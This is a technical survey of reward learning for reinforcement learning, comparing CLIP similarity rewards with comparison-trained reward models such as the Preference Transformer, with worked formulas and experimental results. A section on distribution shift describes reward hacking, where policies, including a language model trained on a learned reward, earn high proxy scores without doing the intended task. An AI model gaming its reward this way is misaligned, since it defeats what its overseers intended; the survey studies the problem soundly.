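# Reward Learning from Human Preferences: CLIP-Based and Transformer-Based Methods Compared

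## Reward models, CLIP, transformers and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

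A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want done have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. The true reward is the score that would correctly reflect what the person wants. Researchers know it in test environments, but not in practice. A reward model is a function that stands in for the true reward by scoring behavior while a policy trains on the scores. It can be learned for the purpose or taken from an existing model.

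Two lines of work build reward functions differently. In one, researchers use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to reward a robot when images of it match a description of its task. In the other, they show people pairs of short recordings, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. Since 2023, one branch of this second line has used a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to fit the reward function.

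### The loop of judging, fitting and training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up the existing idea of learning a reward from comparisons, and later work mostly starts from their set-up, in which three processes run at the same time. In the first, a policy acts in the environment and trains on the current reward model's scores. In the second, a program draws pairs of segments from the policy's behavior and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. A segment is a short stretch of behavior, recorded as a sequence of states and actions or as video frames. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. In the third, supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The updated reward model changes the policy's behavior, which supplies the next clips.

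Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, so 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. With that many, policies performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as policies trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons each, results ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro to failing to clear the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although no one had a reward formula for that behavior.

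They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. They chose clips over still frames because, in the robotics tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result, while a clip takes hardly longer to judge than a frame.

In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes the reward model as taking the place of the environment, except that its builders can shape it. Engineers now apply the same loop to language models, where the "behavior" is a written answer, and the advice is still to keep collecting judgments on the current policy's own output. Lambert calls this an important working assumption of the field in a companion chapter, *Preference Data*, but concedes that the need for it is not well documented.

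### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A comparison tells which of two segments is better and nothing about how much each is worth. To get from such answers to a score, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one item equal the difference between the two items' scores. Let the score $R$ of a segment be the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to its steps. Then

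$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

is the probability that a person prefers segment 1. If the segments score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities agree with what people answered. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

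$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The label $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose segment 1 and 0 if the person chose segment 2, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and a tie sets both to one half. In the example, a person who prefers the segment with score 2 adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. A person who prefers the other one adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The pull on the scores differs as well. An expected answer pushes them further apart with a strength of 0.27, a surprising one pushes them together with a strength of 0.73, and so the fit moves most where it was most wrong.

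Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Segments with scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the policy trained on them. The missing zero also matters in practice because, as Lambert points out for language models, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

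People also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, a large enough score difference makes a contrary answer almost impossible, so a single careless click can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the score difference.

The sum also assumes that each step's reward depends only on the state and action at that step, and that every step counts equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) dispute both assumptions in *Preference Transformer*. A person watching a clip may judge later events in light of earlier ones, and may give one striking moment more weight than the rest. Their reward model, the Preference Transformer, scores each step from the history before it and weights steps by importance. A reward that depends on earlier events as well as the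 present state and action is called non-Markovian.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

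Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs. Matching every image with every text in the batch gives more than a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders together to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the others. The loss is again a cross-entropy. For each image, the similarities to all the texts in the batch become probabilities, and the loss is small when the real caption gets most of the probability. The same calculation runs from each text to all the images. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to produce a caption's exact words, but training a network to match whole captions to images took much less compute for the same quality.

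The resulting model can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. Someone writes each category name as a sentence and picks the sentence whose encoding is closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled examples ResNet-50 was trained on. Later models in the CLIP family keep the two encoders but change the training. According to *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), MetaCLIP uses more and better data, and SigLIP uses a different loss.

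CLIP's loss and the Bradley-Terry loss are closely related. If a batch held only two captions, CLIP's probability for the right one would be exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with scaled cosine similarities in place of segment scores. Radford and colleagues made the scale a learned parameter and capped it at 100. At that cap, a gap of 0.01 in cosine similarity gives a probability of 0.73, so very small differences in similarity can carry a lot of information during CLIP's training. But CLIP takes its right answers from images and text that appeared together on the web, whereas a preference model takes them from a person's judgment of two pieces of behavior.

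In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as a reward model without further training. They wrote a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and, at each step, gave a simulated robot the CLIP reward, which is the cosine similarity between that sentence and a rendered image of the robot. A vision-language model is any model that takes both images and text. CLIP is an early kind, and later kinds also generate text.

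### Self-attention, and why the two labels overlap

A transformer processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, the steps of a segment or the patches of an image. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built it around self-attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For every position in the sequence, the network computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of every position, divides the results by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the length of a key) to keep them from growing too large, and converts them into weights that add up to 1. The position's output is the weighted average of all the values. For all positions at once, this is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. In a segment where a robot drops a cup at step 40, the output for that step can draw on step 12, where the grip slipped, as directly as on step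 39. A causal mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, so each output depends only on the current and earlier positions.

CLIP is a training method and the transformer is an architecture, so a model can be both CLIP-based and transformer-based, as most CLIP models are. Radford and colleagues used a transformer for text in every version. For images, they trained five ResNets, an older design, and three Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat the patches as a sequence (an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 gives 256 positions). Vision Transformers have since become the usual choice. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) describes a Vision Transformer for images and a transformer for text as the standard CLIP configuration. *A Strong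 Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 encoders, including Vision Transformers from all three families.

Learning from comparisons does not require a transformer. Kim and colleagues compare the Preference Transformer with a feed-forward network and a recurrent network, both trained on the same human comparisons. If a CLIP reward and a Preference Transformer behave differently on a task, self-attention is therefore a poor first explanation. The methods differ more clearly in what they learn from and what they score.

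| | CLIP reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of supervision | Captions that accompany images on the web | People's comparisons of recorded behavior |
| Unit scored | One camera frame | A segment of states and actions |
| Output | Cosine similarity between image and sentence | A learned score for each step, combined into a score for the segment |
| What the person supplies | One sentence | Many comparison labels |

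In its pure form, the CLIP method uses no human comparisons. Rocamonde and colleagues had one author watch the finished agents and mark how long they performed the task, but they used this only for evaluation, not in the reward. The user specifies the task only through the wording of a sentence, and the CLIP model learned what such wording means from other people's picture captions, so "learning from human preferences" describes the method only loosely. The method is still attractive because a new task requires only a new sentence, whereas a reward fitted to comparisons of backflips is of no use for kneeling until people judge clips of kneeling. The approaches in the table's columns can also be combined, since a researcher could train a CLIP model further on people's comparisons.

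The word "multimodal" causes a similar confusion because it has two senses in this field. It more often refers to input media, and CLIP is multimodal in this sense because it takes images and text. It can also refer to kinds of human feedback. Kim and colleagues list numerical ratings, demonstrations, comparisons and instructions in words, and users of language models also give thumbs up or down and written criticism. A system that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons is multimodal in this second sense even if its only input is a robot's joint angles. The Preference Transformer is multimodal in neither sense, because it takes states and actions as input and learns only from comparisons. The pure CLIP reward is multimodal only in its input media.

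### Two kinds of shift, and two kinds of failure

Distribution shift is the mismatch between the data a reward model learns from and the data it later scores. It has two causes, which require different tests.

Input shift is a change in scenes, robots, tasks or wording between the reward model's training and its use that the agent's optimization did not cause. Similarly, a spam filter trained on English mail makes mistakes when Portuguese mail starts to arrive, though nobody is trying to fool it. Rocamonde and colleagues encountered input shift in MountainCar, a simple test in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. In the standard version, a bare line drawing, the CLIP reward was too irregular for them to train a successful agent. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, most of their settings reached 100% success. They conjecture that a textured scene is closer to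 the photographs in CLIP's training data.

Optimization-induced shift occurs when a policy moves toward behavior that is rare or absent in the reward model's training data because that behavior scores highly. A spammer causes the same kind of shift by sending a thousand variants of a message through a filter, keeping those that arrive, and varying them again until they resemble nothing in the filter's training mail. Christiano and colleagues saw this shift when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so human error did not cause the failure. The early comparisons had covered too little of the game. Researchers can check for input shift before training a policy by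 trying the reward model on new scenes. Optimization-induced shift is harder to check in advance because the behavior in question emerges only during policy training.

Such a search often leads the policy to false positive rewards, which are high rewards for behavior that has not achieved the task. A false negative is the opposite, a success that receives no reward. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces many false positives to cosine similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors can lie close together even though the outcomes are unrelated. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may collect much of the reward just for picking up the tool. One that services a machine before turning it off has performed both required actions, and the wrong order may barely lower its similarity score. In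 the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's agents settled on the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected harder ones that required good timing.

Newer models still produce false positives. *VLAW*, a robotics paper from February 2026, uses Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a vision-language model that generates text, to judge from 16 video frames whether a robot has succeeded. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model classified a fair number of failures as successes. *VLAW* therefore counts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which significantly reduced false positives in a check against 40 hand-labeled recordings. This method does not use cosine similarity, so cosine similarity cannot be the only source of false positives.

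A false positive is an error in a single score, and it does no harm as long as no policy exploits it. Reward hacking begins when one does: the policy obtains high scores from the reward model without doing what the person wants. Turning this into an exact definition is harder than it looks. If someone trains an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed, the result will be terrible, but nobody would call it hacking, since that reward was never a sensible stand-in. And an agent that ends up mediocre has not necessarily hacked anything. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, handle both cases by starting from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reward $\tilde{R}$ counts as a reasonable proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

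$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}-\tilde{J}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R-J}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $\tilde{J}$ and $J$ are the base policy's average rewards and the $\sigma$ terms their standard deviations. Hacking has occurred if a policy that optimizes such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all drivers' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under a standard model of human driving. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time was worse than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar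 control, and in a language model trained on a learned reward. In each case they could establish this only because they had the true reward to compare against, whereas a designer without one has to observe what the trained agent does.

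## Scoring camera images against a sentence with CLIP

Researchers turned to CLIP because creating a new reward for every task takes too much work. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) argue in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that an agent with many different goals needs many reward functions, and that building even one can be slow and difficult. Human comparisons avoid the programming, but people still have to judge new clips for every new task.

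The case for CLIP is that most of the needed information already exists in the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures people have put online. A model that has learned to match those pictures to their captions must already separate kneeling from standing. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) say a household robot needs a form of "common sense" grounded in human experience, and they look for it in models trained on internet data. With such a model, the user only has to name the goal. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) point out in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* that a sentence can also specify a goal better than a photograph. A photograph of a red chair beside a yellow flower may steer a robot away from a blue chair beside a red flower, whereas "a chair next to a tall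 flowering plant" covers both. The reward should also improve without extra work by the robot's user, because other people keep training larger vision-language models. Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the limitations they found.

### The CLIP reward in the training loop

Written as a formula, the CLIP reward for a state $s$ is

$$r(s)=\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{|\mathbf{t}|\,|\mathbf{v}_s|},$$

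where $\mathbf{t}$ is the encoding of the task sentence and $\mathbf{v}_s$ the encoding of the camera image. The robot's last action and all earlier frames play no part in it.

Rocamonde and colleagues built a training loop around this formula. The program first encodes the sentence, which it does only once. The policy then acts in the simulator, and the program stores each step without a reward. When enough steps have accumulated (3,200 in the humanoid experiments), the image encoder processes their camera images as a batch. The program computes the cosine similarities and moves the steps, now with rewards, into a second store. A standard learning algorithm uses that store to improve the policy, as it would with a game score. For the humanoid, they ran soft actor-critic, which can learn from both old and new experience, for 10 million steps. CLIP's weights stayed fixed throughout the run,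 whereas the loop of Christiano and colleagues updates its reward model during training.

Rocamonde and colleagues ran an early test on CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward trains the agent to balance the pole, since longer episodes collect more reward. Because even a useless reward could therefore appear to work, they removed the rule. With a reward based on a sentence about a pole standing upright on a cart, their agents still reached 100% success in most settings.

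### Goal-baseline regularization

The encoding of an image also reflects the floor, the lighting and the camera position, and these affect the cosine even when they have nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularization to reduce this effect. The user writes a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state, for example "a humanoid robot" to go with "a humanoid robot kneeling". The direction from the neutral sentence's vector to the goal sentence's vector should then represent the change that the user wants. Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the encodings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

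$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\right\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and $\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}$ is the point on that line closest to $\mathbf{s}$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the image vector moves toward the line before the formula compares it with the goal. At 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine similarity. At 1 only the position along the line counts.

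A small example with three coordinates shows the effect. Take $\mathbf{b}=(1,0,0)$, $\mathbf{g}=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $\mathbf{s}=(0.6,0.48,0.64)$. The third coordinate is zero for both sentences, so it stands for something neither mentions, perhaps the color of the floor. At $\alpha=0$ the reward for $\mathbf{s}$ is $0.6\times0.8+0.48\times0.6=0.768$. An image whose encoding equals the baseline $\mathbf{b}$ would get 0.8, so the plain reward is higher for a robot that has done nothing than for this one. The closest point to $\mathbf{s}$ on the line is $(0.816,0.552,0)$, which is 92% of the way from the baseline to the goal. At $\alpha=1$ the reward for $\mathbf{s}$ rises to about 0.999 while the baseline stays at 0.8, so $\mathbf{s}$ now scores higher. At $\alpha=0.5$ the reward for $\mathbf{s}$ is 0.941.

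Suppose the third coordinate reflects whether the robot is toppling over. The plain reward should then be low. An image that matched the goal exactly would score 1, and the gap of 0.232 would push the agent to stay upright. At $\alpha=1$ the gap shrinks to about 0.001, leaving the agent almost no incentive to keep its balance. Rocamonde and colleagues concede that the line may miss relevant information, so they left $\alpha$ adjustable.

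They checked the technique by having an author label camera images as kneeling or not kneeling and measuring how well the reward agreed with the labels. They used the EPIC distance, which in this case equals $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. It is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. Regularization reduced the distance for all four CLIP models they tried, and most for the small ones. It did not help with the poses that the humanoid had failed to learn, where an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made little difference and larger values made the behavior worse. The main humanoid results use no regularization, so the evidence for the technique comes mostly from simple environments and labeled images.

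Cui and colleagues had already tried scoring changes instead of states in 2022. A user who wants the microwave open supplies a picture of a closed one, $G_0$, and of an open one, $G_f$. If $\psi$ stands for the image encoder, $X_0$ for the robot's first camera frame and $X_t$ for its current one, the score is

$$\cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big).$$

In 2022, they used the score to search recordings of a simulated robot kitchen for frames in which a given task was complete. When the goal pictures came from the same kitchen, 90.8% of the 25 frames that CLIP ranked highest were correct. Pictures from the internet gave 60.7% and drawings 41.9%. Goals in words gave 9.8%, slightly below the 11.4% expected from random choice, so CLIP could not supply a usable reward for these tasks from a sentence. A policy trained on recorded data, with similarity to internet pictures as its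 reward, reached about 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for plain imitation of the same data.

### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

A year later, Rocamonde and colleagues got much better results with sentences when the goal was a body pose. They tested eight poses, describing each in one short sentence and keeping the first wording they thought of. For the tasks that failed, they tried other wordings and settings, without major improvement.

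| Pose | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, knees on the floor and outward, feet inward | 100% |
| Standing up | On its feet without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Standing, both arms up | 100% |
| Doing splits | Side splits on the floor, legs stretched | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing, hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
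| Standing on one leg | One foot off the floor, in balance | 0% |
| Arms crossed | Standing, arms crossed and not merely touching | 0% |

Most of these poses had no existing reward formula, and writing one for the lotus position would take some work. The five perfect scores therefore support the claim that a sentence can replace both a hand-written reward formula and labels.

The evaluation behind these results was weak. A single rater, who was an author of the paper, watched 100 recordings per task and estimated, to the nearest quarter, the share of each recording that the robot spent in the pose. A recording counted as a success if the share was at least half, so a robot that knelt for only half of the time would pass. Rocamonde and colleagues call the procedure very basic and possibly biased, and they published videos so that others could judge. They also trained with four random seeds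 and evaluated only the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. A user could make the same selection, because it requires no human labels, but the table doesn't show how many of the four runs produced a good policy. Before these runs, they had also given the simulated scene more realistic colors and repositioned the camera, which turned out to matter.

The failures probably have different causes. The simulated humanoid has round feet, so Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible for it, whatever the reward. They blame CLIP for the failures on the two arm poses, conjecturing that CLIP models of the time could not distinguish small differences in posture. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, whereas kneeling and splits change the whole outline of the body.

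### Model size and wording

The success on kneeling depended on using the largest CLIP model publicly available in 2023. Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the task with four models of increasing size and two seeds each. A ResNet-50 from the original CLIP release and two Vision Transformers, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, all had 0% success. The largest model, ViT-bigG-14, had 100%. All three Vision Transformers were trained on the same public collection of captioned images, so a difference in data does not explain the jump.

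The EPIC distance improved steadily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, while success stayed at zero and then jumped to 100%. The steady improvement in agreement with labels therefore did not show at what size training would begin to work. The test covers only one pose, and its labeled images came from a policy trained on the largest model's reward, so they do not cover whatever the smaller models' policies did.

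Baumli and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a similar trend on different tasks, with the simulator's true reward as a check. They turned CLIP's similarities into a yes-or-no reward. The method needs a list of possible goals. For an image with encoding $f$ and goal sentences with encodings $g_{l'}$, the probability of goal $l$ is

$$p_l=\frac{\exp(f\cdot g_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(f\cdot g_{l'}/\tau)},$$

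and the reward is 1 if $p_l$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. This is the formula from CLIP's own training, with rival goals in place of rival captions. Suppose the goal is to open the calculator on a phone, and the screen has a similarity of 0.27 to the calculator's sentence, 0.25 to the clock's and 0.24 to the mail program's. With $\tau=0.01$ the calculator gets a probability of 0.84, which earns a reward at a threshold of 0.8. If its similarity were 0.26, the probability would drop to 0.67 and the reward to 0. The plain cosine would barely have changed. The price is that the reward now depends on which rivals are on the list. Baumli and colleagues drew the rivals from tasks known to be possible in the environment and kept them fixed during training, so that the same image would always earn the same reward.

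Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated house, where they had to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open the right app. The agents never received the true reward, but it rose along with the CLIP reward, including on goals held out from training, though a gap between the two remained. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, but it might have appeared in a longer run. In the simulated house, they compared CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On a fixed set of recordings, the larger models offered a better trade-off between missing successes and rewarding failures, and agents trained on their rewards also earned more true reward. These results make the size trend more credible than the kneeling test could alone.

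The wording of the prompt also mattered. For the phone tasks, Baumli and colleagues compared four templates. Two gave an order, such as "Open the [TASK] app", and two described the result, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". The more descriptive and specific templates produced better agents. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe pictures and seldom give instructions. A user therefore has to phrase the request as a caption for the finished task, and two people who want the same thing may get agents that behave differently because they worded it differently.

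### Position and movement

CLIP is well suited to judging poses because a single frame shows the whole pose. Many robot tasks depend on the relative positions of objects or on how something moves, and unmodified CLIP models struggled with both.

In 2022, Mahmoudieh and colleagues first tried the simplest option, the dot product of the image and sentence encodings. It worked for balancing a double pendulum, where agents did slightly better than with a hand-written reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues attribute this advantage to chance, since nobody had tuned the hand-written reward for learning from images. The dot product failed when a robot arm had to push one puck close to another, stack two blocks, or place one block to the right of another. In one series of images, a blue object moves toward a yellow one, and the similarity to a sentence about their closeness rises at first but dips in the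 image where they are closest.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues addressed this by separating what is in the scene from where it is. CLIP can locate a red block if one maps which parts of the image contribute most to the match with the words "red block". They took the peak of each such map as the object's position and used simple rules to describe spatial relations. For instance, one object is left of another if its horizontal coordinate is smaller. They used these rules to caption randomly collected images, then trained a CLIP-style model on the images and captions. Agents trained with the new model as the reward did as well as agents trained with the hand-written reward on all three arm tasks. The captions required no human labeling, but someone had to supply the names of the objects, the list of spatial relations and suitable camera views, so the method needed considerably more human input than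 a sentence.

A video encoder can replace the image encoder to capture movement. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for the video game Minecraft. The team collected over 730,000 narrated videos by players, about 33 years of footage, and trained a model called MineCLIP to match 16-frame snippets with the words spoken at the time. Agents trained with the MineCLIP reward succeeded in 83.5% of attempts at hunting a cow, against 48.3% with a carefully hand-written reward. At shearing a sheep, they succeeded in 12.1%, against 52.3% with the hand-written reward. Agents rewarded by OpenAI's unmodified CLIP model scored 0% on all eight animal and combat tasks, including fighting a spider, where an agent rewarded only for success reached 47.8%. As Baumli and colleagues note, MineCLIP agents on these tasks also received the game's true success signal, so their results do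 not show what the learned reward could do alone. Still, the comparison suggests that what CLIP learned from photographs transfers poorly to Minecraft's blocky graphics.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used an existing video encoder, trained on instructional videos of people, instead of training a new model. It sampled 32 frames from each episode of a simulated robot arm and gave a reward only at the final step, equal to the similarity between the video and a description of the task. Because this reward depends on the whole episode, it is non-Markovian, and the learning algorithm still has to determine which steps contributed to it. Agents trained with sentences about closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button earned more than twice the true reward of two imitation methods that had seen one demonstration. A video of someone performing the task could replace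 the sentence.

Sontakke and colleagues also tried ordinary CLIP on the last frame of each episode and found no useful signal. They suspect that a model trained on still images recognizes objects but has no information about motion or about whether a task is complete. The contrast with the kneeling humanoid fits this explanation, since the final frame is enough to show whether the robot is kneeling. A practical weakness of their own method is that they chose the best policy from each training run by its true reward, which a real-world user doesn't have. They acknowledge that a person would have to monitor progress instead.

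Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* that these scores were too noisy to use throughout training. They plotted the scores of three models over expert demonstrations, where a good reward should climb steadily, and found that the curves jumped up and down. They therefore used similarity to many different sentences only in a first phase, to encourage interesting behavior, and put nine tenths of the weight on a separate bonus for novelty. They then trained the agent on the actual task with a hand-written reward. The agent learned faster than it did from scratch, but this method still needs the reward function that a sentence was supposed to replace.

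### Contrastive rewards in 2025 and 2026

The basic formula, cosine similarity to an encoded goal, is still in use. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents learn tasks in stages, describes it as a way to define rewards, and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on autonomous driving, treats it as the technical foundation for rewards from vision-language models. Researchers have also applied it to models that generate text or pictures, and have changed how they convert similarities into a reward.

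In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), the agent is a language model that writes code for a drawing. A program renders the drawing, and a contrastive encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP compares it with the requested caption. As with robots, the reward works for any caption and needs no reference picture. The paper rescales the cosine similarity from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. This keeps the ranking of drawings but halves the differences between their scores, so similarities of 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.60 and 0.65.

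Such differences are small to begin with. *ReCAST* (2026), which trains image generators, explains that the encodings of images and texts lie in separate cones, so their cosines fall in a narrow positive band. A reward of 0.25 therefore means little without something to compare it with. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026), a method for editing pictures, offers two comparisons. The first adapts the difference of encodings that Cui and colleagues used, comparing the change from the original picture to the edited one with the change from the original description to the new one. The second subtracts the edited picture's similarity to the original description from its similarity to the new one. Suppose one edit scores 0.28 for the new description and 0.27 for the old, and another scores 0.27 and 0.20. The plain reward favors the first edit, even though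 it still matches the old description almost as well. Subtracting gives 0.01 and 0.07, which favors the second.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) reverses the usual roles. The video is fixed, the agent writes a text about what it shows, and CLIP scores the text against sampled frames. One version of the reward uses only the best-matching frame, so one good match is enough for a high score. The other splits the text into sentences, averages the scores of the few best-matching frames for each sentence, and then averages over the sentences, so an invented sentence lowers the score even if the rest is accurate. The CLIP score is only one part of the total reward.

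On robot manipulation, *Preference VLM* (2025) and *Large Reward Models* (2026) both depart further from the 2023 method. *Large Reward Models* has a vision-language model generate its judgment as text instead of comparing encodings. *Preference VLM* plots the CLIP reward over an expert's demonstration, as Adeniji and colleagues had done. The curve captures only part of the progress, so *Preference VLM* calls the reward too coarse for fine manipulation and considers further training on human feedback essential.

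## Learning from comparisons of behavior with a transformer

The CLIP reward for a kneeling robot is the same whether the robot lowered itself or fell, because the formula uses a single frame. A person who compares two videos has watched the whole movement. Kim and colleagues designed the Preference Transformer because they thought a plain sum of step rewards poorly described how people judge what they watch.

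A hopping robot that is upside down in midair may be halfway through a flip or about to crash, and a viewer can tell which from the frames before. Kim and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and an eye-tracking study of video game players to support the claim that a few moments count far more than the rest. The players in the study reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

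If this is right, the plain sum needs more labels than necessary. Suppose a person rejects a 100-step clip because the robot fell once. A model that counts all steps equally spreads the blame across steps that were mostly fine, so it needs many more comparisons to find the one that mattered. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier methods needed so much human feedback. Their model is more general than the plain sum because it can also represent a person who judges step by step, using equal weights and rewards that ignore history.

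### A weighted sum of history-dependent rewards

The Preference Transformer gives a segment $\sigma$ of $H$ steps the score

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is computed from the states and actions of steps 1 to $t$, and $w_t$ from those of the entire segment. This score replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward for step 40 can therefore depend on anything up to step 40, while its weight can also depend on what came later. That makes sense for a weight, because whether a turn in a maze was decisive may depend on where it led.

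Kim and colleagues used segments of 100 steps, about three seconds of video. The network first turns each of the 100 states and 100 actions into a vector and adds information about its position in time. A small causal transformer then produces one output vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ per step, based only on the segment up to that point.

The final layer, called the preference attention layer, computes a query $\mathbf{q}_t$, a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value from each $\mathbf{x}_t$. The value is a single number here, and this number is the step reward $\hat r_t$. The layer has no causal mask, so every step can attend to every other, which is why Kim and colleagues call it bidirectional. The weight of step $t$ is the average attention it receives from all steps:

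$$w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_{t'})}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the step rewards. One step's weight can increase only if the weight of other steps decreases.

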